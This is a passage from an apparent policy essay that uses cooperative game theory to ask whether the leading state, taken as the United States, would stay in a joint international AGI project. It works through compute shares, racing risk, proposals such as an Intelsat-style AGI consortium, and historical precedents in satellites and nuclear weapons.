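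Watanabe and Muto prove that the core is always empty if any firm is left without a licence. If every firm has one, the core is non-empty only when licensing all of them is also best for the owner. This never happens in the linear model, but it can when firms sell differentiated products. By analogy, a leader could share AGI more stably with followers that used it in different industries than with close competitors.

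Even when the core is empty, other solution concepts can narrow down the outcome. Watanabe and Muto also use the bargaining set, in which an objection does not count if the player it targets can answer with a suitable counterproposal. When the best number of licences covers at least half the firms but not all of them, the bargaining set gives the owner a single payoff. In the example, the owner gets 32, the two licensed firms get 9 each, and the third firm gets 1. The results hardly change if licence fees are the only payments allowed.

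An AGI leader would use the technology as well as share it, so the model of Lee and Jindapon (2024) is closer in that respect. In their model, one firm in a research contest has an advanced technology and can license it to its competitors for a fixed fee plus a payment that depends on the outcome. A licensing coalition always forms in equilibrium, but its size depends on the firms' bargaining power and the technology's importance. This result supports sharing with some competitors, though not necessarily all.

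### The cost of racing

Wasted effort is only part of what states lose by racing. They may also neglect safety, and the resulting risk can turn an empty core into a non-empty one. In the earlier game with a stronger rival bloc, the leader could secure 90 and the followers 12 as a pair, but the joint project was worth only 100. Now suppose that a race between the leader and the bloc has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would wipe out the gains from AGI and cost A and B a further 10 each. The bloc is then worth

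0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8.

Under the splitting assumption, the leader can still claim 90, because the followers cannot race if they split up. The two claims now add up to 98.8. The core is non-empty and gives the leader between 90 and 91.2.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk comes from teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

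1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

When μ and enmity e both equal 1, two teams face a 50 percent risk and five teams face 80 percent. Halving enmity lowers these figures to 0 and 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent with a lead of 0.3 and 10 percent with a lead of 0.9. A joint project therefore improves safety least for a leader that is far ahead, which already has a strong solo option.

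A long lead is less reassuring if the laggard is willing to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard may neglect safety while it is still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Sharing technology with such a laggard could therefore make the leader safer. The paper also finds that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, which can cancel the benefit.

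*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The contest above makes the chance of winning proportional to effort, so it may understate how much states would lose by racing for AGI.

A larger potential disaster does not necessarily make states more careful. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states may drop safety measures to gain speed if they regard coming second as intolerable. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough relative to the value of winning safely, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it less bad, they may race, or pause only if each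 trusts the other to do the same. In some cases the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

These differences affect the core because a state's claim depends on what it expects if negotiations fail. The two basic patterns in Fudenberg and Koh's model are racing and pacing (holding development back to let safety research catch up). Only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing can be when the risk is high. At intermediate levels, both can be equilibria.

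In that middle range, the value of the leader's solo option depends on whether the states would race or pace without an agreement. In Stamatopoulos's theorem, strong concavity rules out this ambiguity by ensuring a single equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

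## How well could the leading state do alone in 2026?

The leader in 2026 is the United States. The followers are China and the middle powers, a loose term for rich, technically strong countries that are far behind the United States and China in AI, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. No statistic measures v(L), the value to the United States of building AGI alone. Data on computing power (compute), spending and the gap between the best models can only narrow the range of plausible values. The same data give a rough idea of what the followers could secure without the United States.

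### Compute and money

*Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but many of them are less powerful.

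These shares put the United States ahead of China by about seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives nine to one.

American companies plan to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, and the gap has widened since 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year and China nearly $100 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now plan to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years. China also gets less compute for its money, because American export controls keep the best chips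 out of the country.

Most of the American compute belongs to companies, though. Epoch AI estimates that five of them held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Setting v(L) very high means assuming either that Washington could make these rivals pool their chips or that one of them could build AGI with its own share. Parrack puts one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one.

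### The lead in months

Epoch AI also compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In November 2026, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

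None of these figures is precise. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that the size of a gap depends on which models one compares, because labs release models only every few weeks or months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and the best of which are Chinese, have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Either progress has sped up in 2026, or the two methods give estimates of the same gap that differ by about three months.

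Test scores can make the lead look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. A gap that small may still take months to close.

### What the leader must buy abroad

Even a solo programme would depend on foreign suppliers. A single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Many other steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, as Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) notes. The United States leads, but its chipmakers also buy from China, its main rival. Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*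 (2026) reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places the Taiwanese foundry TSMC within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

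The United States could do well alone only if its allies kept selling it chips and chipmaking tools after it left a joint project or refused to join one. If they stopped, it would have to rely largely on the chips it already had. That stock is large, but chips become outdated quickly when new ones are much better, so v(L), the value the leader can achieve alone, would fall.

### What the followers could do without the leader

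China has stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's compute, so its option to build AGI alone clearly has some value. But much of China's compute comes from American chips. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

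China's own chips could not soon fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would be 1 to 2 percent of American production. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the United States cut China off completely, China could probably do much less than its current models suggest.

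A bloc of middle powers would start further behind. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, China about 15 percent, and all other countries except the United States about 11 percent. Even a bloc of every country except the United States and China would have only about 16 percent. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly a thirtieth of what the four American companies plan to spend in a year.

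Published assessments differ on what such a bloc could achieve. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* finds that pooling existing, planned and attainable compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, agrees that a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, but thinks middle powers are not set up to do it at all. He points out that even some American firms close to the frontier are struggling. xAI, for example, now rents out compute to Anthropic.

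Membership is another difficulty. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes the ideal coalition as the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. But Britain, South Korea and Japan may prefer their own deals with the United States, so the realistic starting point is Canada and as much of Europe as will join.

Many of these countries already have ties to the leader. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, which the EU joined in June 2026 after France initially objected. Brookings takes this as a sign that middle powers default to an American framework when they have not built their own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, under which countries develop or steer AI in line with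 their own interests. But it concludes that for many middle powers, the most coherent version of such a strategy is to align with either the United States or China.

A middle-power bloc would also need American chips, at least at first, so its worth depends on whether the leader keeps selling to it, just as the leader's worth depends on whether its own suppliers keep selling.

### Falling costs and closing shortcuts

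Whatever the leading state can do with AI today will soon be cheaper for everyone. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

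If the cost of developing a model fell equally fast, a programme with a ninth of the leader's resources could afford to develop a model at the leader's present level in about ten months. This probably overstates how quickly followers could reach that level, since Epoch's examples concern the price of running a model, and development costs may fall more slowly.

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion and contain two million chips. A bloc of middle powers might therefore get a fairly cheap AGI a year or two after the leader but never be able to afford the latest one.

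Chinese companies have had two other ways to keep up, and the United States moved against both in late 2026. One was to rent American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on physical shipments did not prevent. In November the US government issued a rule to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, because the US government sees a higher risk that chips sent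 there will end up elsewhere.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. It is less certain how well the government can enforce the rule. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the earlier controls, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

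The other way to keep up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though American officials have warned that some forms could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

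An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China could do less without American models to copy than its current models suggest. But a leader that sold access to its AGI would give followers something to copy, so China's position might not be that weak in practice.

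### What a lead of several months is worth

A lead in capability doesn't necessarily bring a lead in value. If AGI's benefits arrived evenly over ten years and a rival caught up after seven months, the leader would have AGI to itself for only about 6 percent of that time. It would then have to share the market, and most of its advantage would have to come from something other than being first.

Several analysts think other things matter more than raw capability. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, so countries should concentrate on deploying them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing in ways other than raw capability, partly from necessity and partly because of Beijing's policies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns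 that a focus on chips and models emphasizes American strengths and hides the markets where China could do well.

The opposing view is that the lead will compound, because AI is increasingly used to build its own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats this recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over American technology controls. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of its rival may do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If China needed seven months to reach the current American level and the United States kept that speed advantage for a year, the American lead would grow to nearly 18 months of Chinese work. Even if its models were no better, the leader could also run far more copies of them in its economy or armed forces.

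The record since 2023 gives limited support to the view that a lead compounds. The gap has varied between four and 14 months with no obvious tendency to grow rapidly, although the United States had much more compute throughout. Copying may have hidden the effect, and AI contributed less to AI research in those years than it does now. Parrack accepts that a research lead is illusory if a rival can erase it by distilling models or stealing their weights. The compounding view therefore depends on American labs having much better security than they do now.

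Revenue is consistent with the view that being first is valuable. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though their models are just months behind. Lower prices and restricted access to foreign markets probably account for part of the difference.

### Illustrative numbers for the surplus test

The remaining quantity is v(N), the value of a joint project. Parrack's estimate suggests that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, adding all the compute outside the United States and China to the 72 percent held by the United States would speed up research by about 12 percent, and adding China's as well would raise this to 18 percent. Partners could contribute more by securing the leader's supplies or ending a dangerous race, but leaks and bureaucracy would reduce their contribution.

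The table tries a low and a high assumption for each quantity. All the numbers are illustrative.

- v(L) is 90 if the lead compounds and foreign suppliers keep selling, and 65 if followers catch up within months.
- v(followers), the most the followers could secure together, is 3 if they stay far behind and 25 if they catch up. A bloc of China and the middle powers is hard to imagine, so the high figure might better describe China alone.
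- v(N) is 92 if the drawbacks of a large membership cancel most of what the partners add, and 110 if the project gains speed and avoids a race.

Each cell gives the cooperation surplus and shows whether it covers v(followers), as the test requires.

| v(L) | v(followers) | v(N) = 92 | v(N) = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 | 27, passes | 45, passes |
| 65 | 25 | 27, passes | 45, passes |
| 90 | 3 | 2, **fails** | 20, passes |
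| 90 | 25 | 2, **fails** | 20, **fails** |

The test fails in three of the eight cells, all with a strong leader. The two failures in the bottom row are implausible because they assume both that the lead compounds and that the followers catch up. They could arise only from incompatible expectations, as in the rivalry game. The failure in the third row is more plausible. There the leader stays far ahead, and the joint project improves so little on what the leader could get alone that even followers worth 3 ask for too much.

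The second and third rows represent the two views of what a lead is worth. The combined value for the leader and followers is 90 in the second row and 93 in the third, so the views differ much more on who gets the gains than on the total. When a follower catches up and takes customers from the leader, v(followers) rises and v(L) falls. If the two changes are equal, the test result stays the same. For v(N) between 90 and 93, the result depends on the view, but above 93 the test passes under both.

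Even where the test passes, the core could still be empty if the followers are dispensable. Partners that mainly offer compute can easily replace one another, but the one or two companies that supply certain chipmaking tools are hard to replace.

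## Do actual proposals for a joint AGI project give the leader enough to stay?

The most detailed proposal for a joint AGI project would give the United States about half of the income and most of the control. Half of the income would probably not be enough to keep the US in the project, so whether it stays depends on how much it values control. Two looser proposals leave the leader with more. Even if a proposal gives the leader too little, the core may be non-empty, because the states could divide the gains from the same project differently.

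### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan, written by the philosopher William MacAskill and published in January 2026, is named after Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

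| Owner | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. Such countries would share half of the 10 percent equally and half in proportion to population, which in effect pays outsiders not to race. They would also get cheap access to the project's models, while members would refuse AI-related trade with everyone else.

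The voting rules give the US more power than its 52 percent share alone would. A simple majority settles most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes. But companies can buy shares without getting votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could pass major decisions alone too. This assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their shares. If they can't, the American majority would be even larger.

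If countries bought the whole 23 percent, the US would need nearly 15 percent from others, about what the eight other founders hold together. The plan's summary adds the safeguard that major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out.

### How much the joint project would have to be worth

Suppose first that the US cares only about its return on equity. It would get 52 percent of the joint project's worth, so it would stay only if

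0.52 × v(N) ≥ v(L), or v(N) ≥ 1.92 × v(L).

The joint project would have to be worth nearly twice as much as an American solo programme for the US to stay. In the illustrative numbers for 2026, v(N) was between 1.02 and 1.69 times v(L), so the plan would fail on equity alone in every case, even where the cooperation surplus covered everything the followers could claim. The plan also gives the followers far more than it needs to. In the base case, where v(N) is 100 and v(L) is 90, the followers could secure 5 without the leader, but the plan would give everyone other than the US a total of 48.

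The 1.92 threshold assumes that members share costs in the same proportions as returns. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, but countries in good standing would apparently get their equity free. If the buyers of the 23 percent also paid only their proportional share of the costs, the US would bear 52/90, or about 58 percent, and the threshold would rise slightly.

The price of the 23 percent matters more. If buyers paid its full value, they would gain nothing, and the project's whole net worth would go to the owners of the other 77 percent. The American share would then be 52/77 of the total, and the threshold would fall to 1.48. Selling the shares at full value would in effect be a side payment to the leader.

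Control lowers the threshold further. Let c be the fraction of the joint project's worth that comes from control over the AGI, and k the fraction of that control that the US would hold. The rest of the worth is income, of which the US gets 52 percent. The joint project must then be worth at least

1 / (0.52 + (k − 0.52)c)

times the solo option. The table gives this multiple for several values.

| Part of the worth that comes from control | US holds 52% of control | US holds 80% | US holds all |
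|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| 70% | 1.92 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 1.30 | 1.05 |

It is hard to say which column applies. The US could decide everyday matters alone, which suggests the last column, but the decisions that matter most with AGI need wider support. The plan also gives other founders kill switches for the data centres and pieces of the encrypted model weights. Each of these safeguards makes the project more attractive to the followers and less attractive to the leader.

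Even with all the control, the US might get slightly less than the 90 it could secure alone. If control makes up 70 of the 100 in the base case and income the other 30, the US gets the 70 plus 52 percent of the income, or 85.6. If buyers paid full value for their 23 percent, the US would get 67.5 percent of the income and a total of about 90.3, just inside the core. A small change in the price of the shares can therefore determine whether the plan is stable.

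### Reasons that raise the joint project's worth

Forethought gives both "carrots" and "sticks" as reasons for the US to join. The carrots raise v(N) and the sticks lower v(L). Lowering v(L) does more to close the gap than raising v(N) by the same amount, because the US receives only part of any increase in v(N). Suppose that half of the joint worth comes from control and the US holds all of that control, so that it gets 76 out of 100. If its solo option is worth 90, it would join if v(L) fell by 14 or if v(N) rose by a little over 18.

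The first incentive, cost-sharing, is weaker than it looks. If allies pay part of the bill, the US saves money, but the allies lose the same amount and v(N) does not change. v(N) rises only if sharing makes the project cheaper or allows a larger one. Belfield suggests lenders might charge less if several governments each took on part of the debt, because the risk would be more diversified. Forethought doubts that one project could easily raise $1 trillion, let alone $10 trillion. Cost-sharing would matter most if AGI were only about as important as electricity or the internet, because if AGI set off explosive growth, almost any bill would be small compared with the gains.

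Talent is a more direct contribution. A joint project might attract researchers who would be unwilling to work on a purely national government project, including some of the best Americans as well as foreigners. Their work would add to v(N) without adding to v(L). The effect is hard to measure and might be small if AI systems take over most of the research.

Partners could also give the project priority for advanced chips and persuade the main suppliers, the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, to expand. But this gives the US a reason to join only if it would not get the same supplies alone. If ASML and TSMC would sell to whoever paid most, an American company could order from them without any treaty. The plan also excludes Taiwan from the founders to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan may be the follower with the largest marginal contribution. Taiwan could buy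 shares like any other country, but it has a strong case for better terms.

The last incentive is that foreign partners would check anyone in Washington who tried to seize power through AGI. American voters might value this highly, but a president deciding whether to join might see it as a drawback. The model treats each state as a single player, so it cannot represent this difference between voters and the president.

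### Threats that lower the solo option

The ways other states could punish the leader include withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, selling them to China instead, closing their markets to American AI, banning their citizens from working on American projects, building a rival AGI, and using force. Counting all of these at full strength would mean adopting the alpha-core's assumption that the other states do whatever hurts the leader most.

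A threat can give the US a reason to join even if the US doubts it will be carried out. Suppose an equipment embargo would cut v(L) from 90 to 50, and the plan would give the US 76. The US would prefer to join if it thought the chance of an embargo was more than 35 percent, since 90 − 0.35 × 40 = 76.

It probably would not think so. The suppliers would lose their largest customer if they imposed an embargo, and the embargo would have little effect on chips the US already had. Belfield points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China and probably could not replace it. That dependence also makes it hard to believe they would arm China instead. The Netherlands and Germany are somewhat freer, but an embargo without the Asian suppliers would be much weaker.

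A threat to close markets is more credible, because governments often restrict imports and can do so in stages. But it would probably hurt the leader less. A country that refused American AGI would give up cheap work and new medicines, while the leader could still use AGI in its own economy. A ban on citizens working on American projects would be harder to enforce against people willing to emigrate.

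A rival programme would raise the followers' claim as well as lower the leader's. Belfield thinks a project without the US could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian talent, and run on cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy, but he considers it very much a second-best option for the allies. Forethought expects a serious rival only if AGI takes longer to arrive.

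Threats of cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war are hardly credible from allies. They are more credible from an excluded rival such as China, but a club of American allies removes that danger only if the rival trusts the club. Belfield suggests it might, because a surprise attack would be hard to prepare in secret if several governments had to agree to it.

Forethought accepts that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider now. It argues that governments would act differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all their power, and that the threats need not be very credible because the plan asks little of the US. The first argument is plausible, but a US that expected AGI soon would also place more value on building it alone. The second holds only if control is worth far more to the US than income, because giving up 48 percent of the equity would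 be a large financial concession.

### A partnership in which the US decides

Belfield wrote his proposal for an allied public-private partnership in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. Its members would be the US and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would begin with a pilot project and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.

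He expects the US to consult the allies but make the final decisions itself. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American agencies would be in charge of security. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. Its partners fall into three tiers, which determine what they pay, how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft.

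The proposal sets no shares, which makes it easier to find a division that is in the core. If control is again worth 70 out of 100 and the US holds all of it, the US needs only 20 of the remaining 30 to match a solo option of 90, which leaves up to 10 for the allies. They would have no vote, only the right to complain and to leave, but this deal may still be better than anything they could arrange without the US.

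A model made up only of states also leaves out the American companies that own most of what the project would need. Belfield thinks that buying them out would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would lead to long legal battles. His partnership would instead let them profit from the project so that they join willingly. But those profits have to come out of the same surplus, which leaves less for the allies.

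Belfield rates his proposal above both a private and a national project on safety, legitimacy and avoiding conflict, but below both on feasibility. He concedes that the US might not want to share, and the fighter programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

### Selling shares in the leader's companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that the leader keep its companies and let foreigners buy shares in them. Governments, funds and private citizens around the world could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The companies could issue some shares with far more votes than others and reserve them for founders or for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The US would still regulate the companies and tax their profits, but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

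The leader gives up very little, because the buyers pay for their shares. Suppose an American AGI company will earn 100, the government will take 20 of that in tax, and foreigners buy 40 percent of the shares. Their shares entitle them to 40 percent of the remaining 80, or 32. If they trust the US completely, they will pay up to 32. At that price, the US ends up with 100, the same as if it had sold nothing.

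If the buyers see a one-in-four chance that Washington will seize their shares, they will pay at most 24. The US then ends up with 92 if it keeps its word. The leader loses 8 through mistrust even if the mistrust is unfounded, so it has a reason to make its promises believable. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres abroad and remote switches that several countries could use together. He also relies on rich and powerful Americans owning shares, since they would lose from any attack on property rights.

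The followers are harder to satisfy. If they pay full value for their shares, the investment is closer to insurance than to a portion of the surplus, because it pays out if the American company wins. Dividends also do not guarantee access to the most capable systems. Bostrom expects that the US might restrict sales of these systems for security reasons, and says that investment on present terms is "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own programmes. A country could own shares and still race, so the states would not get the savings that a joint project brings by ending the race.

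Bostrom thinks countries could start open investment at once, since it is close to how AI companies already raise money. He accepts that other governments might prefer an organisation like Intelsat, partly because their profits would be less exposed to American tax.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US on most matters, other founders share major decisions | US, after consulting allies | Companies and shareholders, under US law |
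| Leader's income | 52% of returns | Open to negotiation | Taxes, retained shares and the sale price |
| Followers' main gain | Equity and some votes | Access and consultation | A hedge against exclusion |
| Do followers give up their own AGI programmes? | Members do | Gradually, if the project succeeds | No |

### How the US shared satellites

Through the original Intelsat, the US shared a technology it could have built alone. The US put the first communications satellite into orbit in 1958. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any agreement existed. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could negotiate.

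The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the 1964 terms. Members paid an estimated $200 million in proportion to their quotas, owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid, and had votes equal to their quotas. The American quota started at about 60 percent, and a 17 percent limit on later members' combined quotas kept it from falling below half. COMSAT managed the system.

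On fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the US also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the US could not ignore Europe. After a sixty-day deadlock, 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions. A member could leave on three months' notice but still owed its share of existing contracts, a modest version of the exit cost discussed earlier.

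The US had promised in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms later. By the time of those talks there were about 69 members, and a participant recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that they wanted an international organisation rather than one that the US dominated. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member of the governing board to 40 percent of the votes (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Major decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three board members regardless of their votes. The US could therefore block a decision only if at least three other board members also withheld their support. COMSAT had given up managing the system by 1979.

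By 1996 the American investment share in Intelsat had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest of any member (GAO, *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations*, 1996). Shares were tied to use of the system, so the American share fell partly because other countries were using it more. The US had also allowed private companies to compete with Intelsat from 1984. Members privatised the organisation in 2001.

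Intelsat shows that a leader may share without being forced to, and may accept a smaller share later in return for speed and control at the start. It is weaker evidence about a leader that could do nearly as well alone. The US could build the satellites alone, but the network was worth far less without partners, so v(L) was well below v(N). A satellite telephone call needed a ground station at each end, and the US needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies. The US also had the political aim of winning over developing countries, which it could hardly do without including them.

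Forethought argues that the US depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. This is true of chips and talent but not of customers, because an AGI would work perfectly well inside one country. Armed forces also built separate satellite systems for their own use, so the US could share the commercial network and keep the sensitive part to itself. That would be much harder with an AGI that could do both commercial and military work.

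### How the US shared atomic secrets

Nuclear weapons are closer to a case in which one state could keep the whole prize. In 1941 British research was ahead, and the British government responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. By the time Britain wanted one, the American project had overtaken Britain's. The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, restored cooperation, barred either country from using the bomb against a third without the other's consent, and let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

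Belfield writes that, in practice, Britain and Canada mainly handed over research and some scientists to a project that the US controlled, and afterwards could not get the bomb from the US. The McMahon Act of August 1946 ended most US sharing of nuclear information, including with Britain. Britain then built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958, Britain and the US signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which resumed cooperation on weapons design.

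The events of 1946 fit the theory fairly well. Once the US had working bombs, British scientists added little to what it could do alone, and an agreement between two leaders did not bind Congress. But the strong solo option was only one cause. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the act, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made them anxious about leaks. That fear had some basis. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging atomic spy, had come to the American project as a British scientist, though several of the other spies were American.

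The resumption of sharing in 1958 is harder to explain by the US's ability to build alone. The US had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and thousands of weapons by 1958, so it resumed sharing when it needed help least. Britain's own weapons had raised what it could secure alone, which by itself makes a stable division harder to find. But they also meant that the US gave away less by sharing, since Britain had already worked out most of the information for itself, and that Britain had designs to offer in return. American law reflected this in 1958 by allowing the exchange of weapons design information only with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the US more interested in pooling effort with an ally.

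## Can a stable division stay stable as the leader pulls ahead?

The core is defined for games in which agreements are binding. The wartime atomic agreement did not hold for long once the US had working bombs, and an agreement to share AGI could break down in the same way. Each month of joint work increases what the leader could take if it left, so a division that satisfies the leader at signing may not satisfy it near the end of the project.

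### A two-date example

Suppose the leader (L), A and B start a joint project worth 100. At signing, L's solo option of building AGI from the beginning is worth 60. Shortly before completion it is worth 95, because L could then leave with the project's models and know-how. A and B could together secure 12 at signing with a modest programme of their own, but only 2 later, because they close that programme when they join.

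| | At signing | Shortly before completion |
|---|---|---|
| L | 60 | 95 |
| A or B alone | 0 | 0 |
| L with one follower | 75 | 97 |
| A and B | 12 | 2 |
| Joint project | 100 | 100 |
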